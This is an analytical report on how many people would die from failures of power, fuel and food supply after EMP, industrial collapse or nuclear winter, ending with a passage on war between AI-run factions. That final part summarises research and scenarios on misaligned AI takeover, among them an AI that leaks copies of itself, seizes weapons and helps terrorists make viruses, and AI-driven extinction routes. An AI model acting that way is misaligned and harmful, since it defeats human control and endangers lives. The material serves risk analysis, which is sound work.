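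The comparison can also be too optimistic, because a country that lost its power today would not have the equipment of 1860 or 1930. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920. The country now has far fewer, most of them have never pulled a plough, and breeding enough to replace them would take decades. Steam locomotives, village mills and hand pumps are nearly all gone too. The commissioners also wrote in their 2017 report that people in the 1800s had "many skills and assets necessary for survival without today's infrastructure". If fuel ran out, American farms might feed fewer people than they did in 1860.

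Old census figures therefore can't show how many people the country could feed without power. Models of crop yields without industry are a better guide, because they are based on today's land and seeds.

### Would everyone above the limit die within the year?

Even a correct carrying capacity wouldn't give the number of deaths in the first year. It is the number of people a country can feed from what it produces each year, but in the first year people can also eat stored food. Wood himself allowed for this in 2004, when he expected people to miss the harvest and "starve the following winter". If the power failed in November, just after the maize harvest, the first harvest that farmers could miss entirely would be almost a year away.

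In his report for the Commission, Pry wrote that regional warehouses held enough food to feed 320 million people for 30 days. Those stocks would begin to spoil within days without refrigeration. His figure does not include the grain on farms and in silos. In recent years, the country has held around 90 million tonnes of maize and wheat at the start of September, when maize stocks are near their lowest. That would feed everyone for about 14 months at 0.6 kilograms per person a day. Most of the maize normally goes to animals and ethanol plants, but people can eat it.

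Livestock would add to this. The country has nearly 90 million cattle, and if each provided 150 kilograms of meat, they would supply everyone's calories for about six weeks. Farmers could keep cattle on grass and slaughter them gradually, which would reduce the need for frozen storage. Every animal killed early would also leave more grain for people.

Fuel for farming might last longer than Wood assumed. The United States usually holds about a month's supply of diesel, and farms use roughly a twentieth of the diesel the country consumes. If farms got the whole stock, it would last them about 20 months. But hospitals, waterworks and lorries would need much of it, and someone would have to get it out of the tanks without grid power.

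By these rough calculations, the country would probably not run out of food within the year. The best argument for the fifth premise is that the food wouldn't reach people. Most of the grain is in the Midwest, while much of the population lives near the coasts. A minimal ration for everyone comes to about 200,000 tonnes a day, or around 20 trains of 110 wagons each. American railways normally carry more grain than that, but they depend on signals, telephones, fuel deliveries and paid crews. Towns would then have to hand out the grain to millions of households that might have no clean water to cook it in.

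The 2019 review cites an estimate that people are incapacitated after two weeks without food, so distribution would have to start within weeks of household supplies running out. Petermann and colleagues doubted that Germany could distribute food well even in a two-week regional blackout. Mass starvation is therefore possible while the silos are still full.

The population could also fall below the carrying capacity. Hungry people may eat the seed grain and breeding animals, which would reduce the next harvest and leave the country able to feed fewer people than its land could support. Infections, violence and the loss of medicines would kill people whether or not there was enough food. The fifth premise could therefore be too optimistic in the long run, even though its one-year deadline has little support.

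### Why the toll could still be enormous

Defenders of the 90 percent figure are right that no modern country has lost its electricity, fuel, telecommunications and outside help all at once for a year. Death rates from past blackouts and wars could therefore greatly understate how many people would die in a country that did.

One can also easily reach a very high estimate without the carrying-capacity argument. If half of all Americans received no food for three months after their own supplies ran out, nearly all of that half would die, for a toll of around 50 percent of the population. Whether that happened would depend on whether governments, railways and farmers could keep a crude distribution system going, not on how many people lived in the United States in 1860.

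The experts who warned about EMP sometimes admitted how little they could calculate. Gordon Soper, another future commissioner, testified in 1999 that the consequences for the country's electronic infrastructure were "simply not calculable to any degree of certainty". Graham said in 2004 that the United States had no way to model how so many damaged systems would interact. These admissions are reasons to doubt any confident estimate, whether 90 percent or 1 percent.

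At the 1999 hearing Wood also criticized NASA's claim that a space shuttle had one chance in 100,000 of crashing on any flight. He said that investigators looked for the basis of that number after the *Challenger* disaster and found "no analysis whatsoever". The 90 percent figure has no calculation behind it either, since it comes from an expert agreeing with a novel. But the shuttle was far more dangerous than NASA had claimed, so the lack of a calculation is no reason to think that the true death toll would be small.

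## Food production and trade without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die relies on the farming of the 1800s as a guide to what the country could grow without power. Several researchers have instead modelled today's farmland, and they estimate that harvests would fall to between half and two-thirds of their usual size once stocks of fuel and fertiliser ran out. A shortage on that scale could kill anywhere from millions to billions of people, depending largely on who got the remaining food.

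### What farming takes from industry

Factories that make nitrogen fertiliser from air and natural gas need a steady supply of gas and electricity. Other factories make pesticides and refine diesel. About 20 percent of the world's cultivated land is irrigated, and it produces 40 percent of the world's food. Electric or diesel pumps supply much of the water.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much yields depend on each of these inputs. The last column below compares yields on land that uses the most of an input with yields on land that uses none, all else being equal.

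| Input | When farmers would feel its loss | Modelled loss of yield without it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | Within days or weeks in dry weather | 40% for maize |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | At the next crop | 45% for wheat and rice |
| Pesticides | At the next outbreak of pests, weeds or disease | 39% for wheat |
| Machinery | When the diesel ran out | 36% for soya |

Fertiliser would run short first. The world makes about 12 percent more nitrogen fertiliser each year than its farms use, and Moersdorf and colleagues treat that surplus, about six weeks' supply, as the stock. They put world diesel stocks at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent. Farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so farms could run for 16 months if they got all the diesel. The researchers assume that essential transport would run on petrol, which seems optimistic because most lorries and large generators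 burn diesel.

Losing seed supplies would also reduce harvests, because farmers who grow hybrid maize usually buy new seed every year and get lower yields from seed they save. Moersdorf and colleagues left out improved crop varieties because they lacked worldwide data, and think their estimated losses are too small as a result. Food can also be lost after the harvest if cold storage or transport fails. Dry wheat keeps for years in a silo, but milk spoils within days, and maize harvested wet will go mouldy if the farmer can't run a dryer.

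### Harvests after a worldwide loss of industry

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a disaster that disables power grids worldwide and stops industry for years. They list high-altitude nuclear explosions, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks and an extreme pandemic as possible causes. The evidence that an attack could black out even one country for a year is very weak, so this scenario is a worst case.

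They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and gathered data on wheat, maize, rice and soya, which together supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. They then fitted an equation of this form for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. A field that would lose 40 percent of its yield without irrigation and 30 percent without machinery would keep 42 percent (0.6 × 0.7) with neither. The researchers fitted the equation to 80 percent of the cells and checked it on the rest.

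The simulation of the first year removed all irrigation that needs powered pumps, cut fertiliser and pesticides by about 90 percent and kept farm machines running. The simulation of later years also removed the machines and all manufactured fertiliser and pesticides, leaving only manure from the cattle that would pull the ploughs. Assuming one animal for every five hectares, and about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year in each animal's manure, each hectare would get about eight kilograms. That is roughly a tenth of the fertiliser nitrogen that the average hectare of cropland gets now.

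| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya | 15% | 42% |

Crop yields would fall most in the regions that use the most inputs. Losses in North America and Oceania would rise from about 30 percent in the first year to 48 percent later, and in Europe and South America from 25 to 44 percent. Averaged over both periods, Asia would lose 32 percent and Africa 26 percent. Some intensively farmed areas would lose up to 75 percent. African farmers would lose less mainly because many of them already work without these inputs and get low yields.

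The method's main weakness is that it compares different places. Farmers who have never had tractors have trained animals, hand tools and enough workers, but an American farm that lost its tractors would have none of these. At five hectares per animal, the United States would need about 25 million trained oxen to work the land it now harvests, and it has almost none. American losses in the second year could therefore be well above 48 percent.

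Comparing places can also confuse cause and effect. In the model, rice yields rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, perhaps because farmers spray most where pests are worst.

Even a much smaller harvest could feed the United States. The country grows roughly 430 million tonnes of maize and wheat in a normal year, and a minimal ration for everyone would take about 75 million tonnes. If people ate the grain themselves, yields would have to fall by more than 80 percent before those two crops could not supply that ration. A carrying capacity of 30 million people is hard to reconcile with these figures.

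### Food imports

Countries that depend on imports have fewer alternative sources of food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how the later-year yield losses would affect international trade in the same four crops. It starts from 2022 trade and cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. In the model, most countries lose 20 to 30 percent of their wheat imports, and some in Africa and Europe lose 40 to 60 percent.

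These figures are probably too low, because a government is unlikely to keep exporting the same share of a much smaller harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of grain, uses 60 million and exports 40 million. If its yields halve, in the model it exports 20 million tonnes and keeps 30 million, half of what it used before. Its government would be more likely to ban exports altogether. Jehn's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Existential Crunch, 2026), written for a United Nations panel, warns that one export ban could lead to another, as happened on a much smaller scale in the rice crisis of 2007–08.

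A few exporters matter far more than the rest. In Jehn and colleagues' model, the food trade network weakened slowly when countries were removed at random, but collapsed after losing 10 to 20 percent of countries when the busiest exporters were removed first. The model leaves out ports, ships and payments, all of which need electricity. However, much of the maize and soya that countries import goes to animals, so a country that lost half its imports could often make up part of the loss by eating its feed grain.

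### From a smaller harvest to hungry people

A rough food balance for a country that can't import looks like this:

share of need met = (calories grown − animal feed − biofuel − waste + stocks) ÷ calories needed

For example, suppose a country has 100 million people who each need 2,100 kilocalories a day. In a normal year its farms grow 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, of which 2,000 go to animals and biofuel. Yields then fall by 45 percent, which leaves 2,750. The country also has four months of food in store, which adds 700 kilocalories per person per day if spread over a year. For simplicity, the table leaves out meat, milk and the seed farmers must keep.

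| Feed and biofuel | Waste | Share of need met by the harvest | With stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount as before | 25% | 27% | 60% |
| Same share of the harvest as before | 25% | 59% | 92% |
| None | 25% | 98% | 132% |
| None | 10% | 118% | 151% |

The same harvest meets between about a quarter and more than all of the country's food needs, depending on how much goes to animals and fuel and how much people waste. Stocks can be used only once, so the third column is the better guide to the second year.

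Distribution can matter just as much. In the third row, the harvest provides 2,063 kilocalories a day for each person. If everyone got that much, almost nobody would starve, but if the richest 60 percent kept eating 3,000, the other 40 million people would have about 660 each, and many would die within months.

Sharing food equally doesn't always save the most lives, though. In the first row, dividing the harvest equally would give everyone 563 kilocalories a day, too little for an adult to survive on for long. Giving full rations to 27 million people instead would keep them alive. A model that estimates only the share of need met is therefore not enough to work out how many people would die.

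### Could a country survive with no farming at all?

In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asked whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died overnight and nothing would grow again. Richards assumed that factories, power stations and roads would keep working, which is roughly the reverse of a blackout.

The estimate of stored food applies to both disasters. In September, just before the main harvest, the United States has enough to feed everyone for 21 to 22 months. In December it has enough for almost 70 months. These figures assume that people eat 2,100 kilocalories a day, that consumers waste 13 percent of their food instead of 33 percent, and that no crops go to animals or ethanol plants. They support the view that Americans would have enough food for the first year of a blackout if they could transport and distribute it.

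The sources in the September estimate add up to 685 days: 617 days of stored crops, 24 of stored meat, milk and eggs, and 44 from slaughtering livestock. The country's chickens, pigs and cattle contain 165 days of food, but Richards expects that people can process and store only about 30 percent of it. Extra fishing might add a month, and converting paper mills and breweries to turn wood into sugar might add three months.

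After that, Americans would have to eat food that isn't grown in fields. Growing crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times the country's present electricity production. Richards prefers feeding natural gas to edible bacteria, which companies already do to make animal feed. Producing enough calories for the whole population this way would take about 16 percent of the country's gas production, electricity equal to 6 percent of its current use, and $530 billion worth of new factories. The bacteria don't provide a complete diet, and after a September disaster there would be barely enough time to build the factories.

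Food grown from bacteria would not help much in a long blackout, because the bacteria need gas pipelines, steel tanks and electricity. Moersdorf and colleagues say the same of most replacement foods, including those that several of them research at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that plans for global food shortages. Without industry, people would have to rely mainly on older methods, such as ploughing with animals and growing more beans, which add nitrogen to the soil. Factory-made foods would be most useful when the harvest fails but the factories survive, as could happen in a country that stayed out of a nuclear war.

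### Nuclear winter

If enough soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could block sunlight and cool the ground for years. Scientists call this nuclear winter. An explosion high enough to produce a HEMP would not cause it, because it wouldn't set cities on fire.

In the 1980s, an international group of scientists studied food supplies in 15 countries with about 63 percent of the world's population. They concluded in SCOPE's *Food Availability After Nuclear War* that food problems could be the largest single cause of death after a nuclear war.

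The best-known modern estimate comes from Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022). They simulated the weather after six nuclear war scenarios with a climate model, then fed the results into crop and fishery models to estimate the calories available in each country. In the largest scenario, cropland cools by up to about 15°C, whereas the last ice age was on average about 5°C colder than today.

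The table shows the results, with soot in millions of tonnes. The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes everyone without food dies.

| Soot | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Indirect share if all of them died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
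| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 90% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 95% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 94% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 94% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 94% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 94% |

These numbers come from a scenario in which all international food trade stops, people eat all stored food in the first year, and farmers grow the same crops in the same places. The only large adaptation is that people eat half of the grain that would have been fed to animals.

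The end of trade explains a large part of the hunger, and in the smallest war it may explain all of it. Xia and colleagues calculated that if trade had stopped in 2010 with no war and no soot, each country's own food could have supported only 94.8 percent of the world's people. The other 5.2 percent of the 6.7 billion people in the study is about 350 million, more than the 255 million in the smallest war. (The count for the war is lower because it lets people eat half of the animals' grain, while the 2010 figure does not.)

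In the model, everyone could survive the first five cases if people ate all the crops that now go to animals, wasted no food at home and divided food equally across the world. People would starve in those wars because food was distributed unequally. In the sixth case, crop production falls by about 90 percent, and the world would have too little food even with these measures.

The effects would vary greatly between countries. If Americans ate half the grain they feed to animals and exported nothing, they would have about as much food with 16 million tonnes of soot as in 2010, but 60 percent less with 37 million tonnes and 99 percent less with 150 million. Australia would do much better than most countries because it has a mild climate and grows a lot of wheat, which tolerates cold.

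### Are people without food the same as deaths?

Xia and colleagues counted people without food by assuming that as many people as possible received 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else received nothing. This expresses a food shortage as a number of people instead of calories. But they also wrote that more than 5 billion people "could die" from a war between the United States and Russia, so they treated the number without food as equivalent to the number who could die. The announcement of their study, *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022), said that more than 5 billion would die of hunger. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* used more cautious wording, describing 5 billion people as "on the brink of death".

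Fewer people could die than Xia and colleagues estimated. They did not subtract people killed in the war from the number who need food, and they left out new crops and replacement foods. Some hungry people would also move, trade or receive help.

The death toll could also be higher. The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which a war that burned hundreds of cities would surely cause. Governments might share food among more people than it could keep alive. Cold and disease would also kill people who had enough to eat. Existential Crunch cites a study which found that deep frost would probably disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

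Treating the two as the same is most reasonable for the largest war, in which crops would provide 90 percent less food and most people would die unless they found something else to eat. It is much less reasonable for the smaller wars because, in the model, the world still produces enough food for everyone.

Jehn and colleagues' trade model covers a middle case between full trade and none. With 37 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, most countries would lose 50 to 100 percent of their food imports. These losses are worse than those from a worldwide loss of industry, because the cold from the soot would ruin harvests in several of the largest exporters, including the United States, Canada and Russia. If both disasters happened together, many countries would lose 70 to 100 percent of their food imports.

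### How much could adaptation and trade help?

In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues modelled the 150-million-tonne case with a much more active response. They too read Xia and colleagues' result as a death rate, which they put at 75 percent. For each month over ten years, their model sets when stored food is eaten, what animals are fed and how much new food is produced. The percentages below are the share of the world's minimum calorie needs met in the worst month.

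| Response | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and feed and biofuel crops redirected to people after 6 to 12 months | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing stocks and feeding people before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also replacement foods | 68% | 109% |

The replacement foods are cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar from wood and protein from gas-fed bacteria. Without trade, they add 17 percentage points, while the simpler measures add 36. Rationing and using animal feed as food are also easier to carry out because they need no new factories, so the result for the simpler measures is more believable than the result for the full set.

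The figure of 109 percent is very optimistic. It assumes that people would build 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, roughly the area of Mexico, and convert factories within months of the worst war in history. The model leaves out destroyed infrastructure, frozen water pipes, fighting, hoarding and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seeds. Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best-case response and say the share of needs met is probably an upper limit on the share of people who would survive.

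Nearly all of this research on replacement foods comes from ALLFED, which advocates preparing to make them, so an independent test would be valuable. ALLFED's researchers do not claim that the foods would reach everyone. Jehn writes in Existential Crunch that producing enough food would be physically and technically possible, and that the main difficulties would be trade, distribution and cooperation. Researchers have hardly studied how countries could maintain these after a nuclear war.

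### How much soot would rise?

All the nuclear-winter figures depend on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, because smoke that stays in the lower atmosphere usually falls or washes out within weeks. That amount depends on how much burnable material a modern city contains, whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, how much of the smoke is black soot and how high it rises. Estimates range so widely that, according to Existential Crunch, some imply nuclear winter is impossible and others that it is guaranteed.

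*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, which nuclear winter would undermine by making even a successful first strike suicidal. This interest may explain some of what the laboratories choose to study, but it can't show whether their fire models are wrong.

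There are better reasons to be cautious about both sides. Los Alamos has not made its data and code easily available, so outsiders can't repeat its calculations. Many of the studies that predict severe cooling, including Xia and colleagues', come from a small group of researchers and rely on the same climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

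Observations of large forest fires support one step of the theory. After fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, sunlight heated the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 7,500 times less than in the largest war, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and did not endorse either side's estimate of the soot. Of the steps between a war and its effects on society, it found the most uncertainty in the first and last, how cities burn and how societies respond, and noted that errors accumulate from one step to the next. It concluded that researchers don't yet have the data or models to link a particular nuclear war to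 a particular effect on society. This limitation applies directly to the famine estimates.

The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in Xia and colleagues' largest case. The committee thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the panel encouraged researchers to focus less on extreme cases.

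The National Academies cite an estimate that a smaller war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would reduce the production of major crops by 3 to 16 percent on average, with the heaviest losses in temperate regions such as the United States, Europe and China. The estimate does not account for shortages of labour, fuel, fertiliser or seed. Poor importing countries could suffer most from the resulting food shortage.

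The committee's main recommendation was that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. The crop models also need testing, because nobody has calibrated them for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are now growing plants in chambers under those conditions. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war expects to publish its assessment in 2027.

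## War between AI-run factions and the share of deaths from infrastructure failure

No study has measured or modelled what share of deaths in a war between AI-run factions would come from infrastructure failure rather than weapons. An AI-run faction is a state, company or other group in which AI systems make most of the military and economic decisions. None has fought a war yet, so there are no deaths to count. Researchers have instead written about the related questions of how many people would die if AI systems seized power from humanity and how competition over AI might lead to war between states.

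### Deaths in an AI takeover

The most explicit estimates concern AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs (those that badly defy their developers' intentions) gain effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that there would then be a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and that about 35 percent of people would die in the remaining cases, for an overall average of about half of all living people. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

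Most of these deaths come from two sources. AIs might expand industry so far that they destroyed the environment people live in, which Greenblatt thinks would kill about 30 percent of people on average. If that didn't cause extinction, he thinks the takeover itself would kill around 25 percent. Neither category separates deaths caused by infrastructure failure from deaths caused by weapons. Deaths from the takeover could include both people infected with an engineered disease and people who starved because fighting had stopped the food lorries.

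Greenblatt gives reasons to expect more deaths when several AIs compete. Weaker AIs might have to kill more people to be confident of winning, and having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from a pandemic. AIs in an industrial race might also be unable to spare resources for people without falling behind. Deliberate killing would add to the direct deaths, and the race for resources would mostly add to the indirect ones.

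RAND, an American research organisation, asked in a 2025 study whether a hostile AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone, though isolated communities would be hard to reach. A few hundred million tonnes of very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The team considered only complete extinction, not the collapse of society, so its conclusions don't cover most deaths from blackouts or hunger.

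Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans and could order some people to kill others. That may be a good answer on extinction, but it doesn't apply to a war between factions, because a faction with an armed rival isn't in control and can't take its time.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cover many routes to catastrophe, including takeover, human misuse and military escalation, but do not specifically analyse a war between AI-run factions or give a probability of extinction. They usefully distinguish cascading failure, which they call propagation, from common-mode failure, in which one weakness brings down several services together. A waterworks can run on its generator for some days if attackers cut only the electricity,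 but the generator may not help if they exploit a flaw in control software that the waterworks shares with the grid, because the pumps lose their controls too.

### War between AI powers

Most writing about war between AI powers concerns its causes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China could make war more likely. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they could win. Fear that a rival was about to pull far ahead could make a state quick to strike.

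In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine whether smaller wars could draw in the great powers, help terrorists or make people more likely to lose control of AI. They leave out the direct harm from conflict, partly because they consider its historical baselines well established. That is reasonable for deaths in battle, which their sources count, but the disputes over Congo and Yemen show that the baselines for indirect deaths are not well established.

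*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a conflict between AI-directed forces in dollars. In its scenario, an American AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and both sides then mobilise AI-directed systems. It puts the cost at $5.5 trillion, with a range of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, by averaging two existing estimates for a conflict over Taiwan. Both estimates cover only trade disruption, not the direct costs of fighting. The figure can't be converted into deaths, because a lost shipment of phones costs far more than a lost shipment of rice but harms nobody's health.

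The most detailed story about rival AIs is AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario set mainly in 2027. A misaligned American AI leaks copies of itself, and more than a dozen governments start using it. It gains control of many of their weapons and works with terrorist groups to make viruses. After an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the misaligned AIs offer a settlement to a rival system that is loyal to the United States. The loyal system agrees, partly because a war would cause so much death and destruction. Since the war never happens, the scenario provides no basis for estimating its death toll.

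*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that delegating decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. But it defines conflict broadly enough to include a failed trade negotiation, so it is little help in estimating deaths.

### The argument that infrastructure failure would kill most bystanders

The argument is that a war between AI-run factions would kill more people through the loss of services than through weapons. The factions need electricity, chips, data centres and transport, which makes these obvious targets, and people who take no part in the fighting depend on the same systems. The damage would outlast people's reserves, because attackers would strike the repair crews or the factions would first restore what their machines needed. No unharmed country would be able to send aid. The factions would also aim most of their weapons at machines and equipment,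 which would limit deaths from the weapons themselves.

Each step of this argument holds only in some kinds of war. If every step held, most bystander deaths would be indirect.

### Data centres and power stations as targets

Armed forces have begun to attack data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Data centres are hard to defend because they are large and can't move.

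Some strategists expect attacks on the power supply as well. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the world through AI. According to IAPS's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that propaganda could stir up local opposition to the electricity and water projects that serve data centres.

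However, a faction that runs on electricity has good reason to protect the grid it uses. How much this helps bystanders depends on whether its enemy uses the same grid. If two factions in one country share a grid, neither can easily black out the other without harming itself. Countries with separate grids would each want to defend their own but might gain by wrecking the other's, unless they feared retaliation or hoped to capture the power stations intact. The United States in Iraq and Russia in Ukraine both attacked grids that they didn't depend on.

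If attackers hit only the data centres, far fewer people would die. The strikes on Yandex made it harder for Russians to send email, make payments and find their way around. Amazon reported that most customers affected by the strikes in the Gulf had been able to resume operations in other regions. That would be much harder in a war that reached every region, and food deliveries could stop if nobody could pay for them. But handing out food without card payments is easier than pumping a city's water without electricity.

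Hendrycks and colleagues also advise putting AI infrastructure far from population centres. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people directly, but distance wouldn't protect a city that shared the data centre's power lines. The advice could reduce total deaths while raising the share that are indirect.

### Separate power for machines

People and AI systems both depend on electricity, gas and ports, but only AI systems depend on advanced AI chips. Destroying the factories that make those chips could cripple an AI-run faction for years, and hardly anyone would die from the chip shortage.

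Data centres may not share a power supply with nearby towns. Some AI companies have installed gas-fired generators at their data centres because a grid connection can take years. An attacker could shut down these data centres by hitting the generators, and the towns would keep their electricity. The attacker might instead cut the gas pipeline, which would be worse for bystanders because the same pipeline may also supply public power stations and home heating.

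A faction with its own power supply also has less reason to repair the public grid. If its data centres depended on the grid, it would have to restore the grid to keep them running, which would also bring back power for the public. Separate power could therefore make public blackouts less likely but harder to end.

A faction that needs human workers has another reason to keep services going. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI could cause extinction only if it could carry on without human support. Until a faction reaches that point, it needs engineers, miners and drivers, who need food and water. This protects a power station's staff much better than it protects pensioners in a town that the faction has no use for.

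### Repair under fire

Many attacks would do little lasting damage. The best-documented cyberattacks on grids cut off electricity for hours, and a precise strike on a data centre need not cause a public blackout. Most hospitals and waterworks have enough diesel for several days. Most of the deaths described in the argument would require a longer blackout, and attackers would probably have to keep hitting whatever crews repaired to make it last months.

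In a war of repeated strikes, the average outage depends on two lengths of time:

share of time without power = repair time ÷ (repair time + time from repair to next strike)

If crews take 30 days to restore a region's power and the next strike comes 30 days after that, people lack power half the time. If AI labour cuts the repair time to 15 days, they lack it a third of the time. But the attackers have AI too, and if it lets them strike 15 days after each repair instead of 30, people again lack power half the time.

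There is little evidence that AI labour would speed up repair. The misaligned AI in the AI Futures Project's fictional story helps countries recover quickly from cyberattacks. Real AI agents could probably find faults, plan the order of repairs and work out how to route power around missing equipment. But they can't build transformers without factories, and buyers already wait years for large transformers.

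The US government already treats grid equipment as a matter of national defence. Sofi (2026) reports in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* that in April President Trump issued two determinations on grid and large-scale energy infrastructure under the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding the supply of goods needed for defence. Large numbers of capable robots could speed up manufacturing and repair, but an enemy could attack the robot factories.

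The Gulf data centres are a useful test because their owner, Amazon, is rich and has plenty of AI. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they were still offline in September, about six months after the strikes. Amazon may have been slow to rebuild partly because the drones could return. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in October Iran's security chief threatened to target data centres if the fighting resumed. A threat can therefore delay repairs even without a new strike. Still, a government would presumably work much faster to restore a city's electricity than Amazon has to rebuild its data centres.

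The argument also depends on factions supplying energy to machines before people. Water, sewage and farming use only a small part of a rich country's electricity and diesel, so a faction that set aside perhaps a tenth of its energy for these services could probably prevent most deaths from thirst, dirty water and hunger.

Greenblatt argues in notes for Redwood Research that even a very weak motivation to keep people alive could often save them after a takeover, because it would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually get. Giving up a tenth of the available power is a much larger sacrifice, especially if the faction might lose the war without it. Greenblatt also makes an exception for AIs that are in an industrial race and can't coordinate, and a war is an extreme case of this. A faction would therefore need a much stronger motive to spare people during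 a war than after winning one.

### Aid from outside

Outside aid has probably limited deaths in long blackouts such as those in Puerto Rico and Ukraine. The argument holds only if a war would cut off this aid.

Most wars leave many countries untouched. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The world's ports and farms kept working through all of them. Even in a war between the United States and China, grain exporters such as Brazil and Argentina might be able to send food. A rival faction might also send some to win over the population.

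Aid would be less reliable if the factions blockaded each other's ports or the war disrupted world trade. It would also be less reliable if each faction operated in many countries, as the leaked AI does in the AI Futures Project's story, because attackers might then strike data centres and power stations on several continents. Only a worldwide failure would remove all outside help, and the evidence that any attack could cause one is very weak.

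### Would weapons kill fewer people?

Machines could replace many of the soldiers who would otherwise die. Daponte estimated that soldiers killed in the war made up 56,000 of about 95,000 direct deaths in Iraq in 1991. If drones fight other drones, direct deaths could fall sharply while deaths from dirty water stayed the same. The indirect share of deaths would then rise even though the war had become less deadly.

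Nuclear or biological weapons could easily reverse this. A single nuclear warhead could kill more people in a city than weeks without electricity would kill in a whole country. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. They also note that some analysts fear AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. A state that expected to lose its nuclear weapons might be tempted to use them first.

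Deaths from disease spread by a biological weapon count as direct, because infection is the weapon's own effect. Pathogens are the weapon most likely to kill more people worldwide than infrastructure failure. A faction could use them against its enemies without damaging its own data centres, although it would put at risk any human workers it still needed.

In the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled, most of the indirect deaths would result from soot blocking sunlight rather than from broken power stations. Indirect deaths could make up over 90 percent of all deaths in such a war, with infrastructure failure causing a far smaller share.

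### Three illustrative cases

The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They use this formula:

indirect deaths = person-days without power × death rate + people who starve

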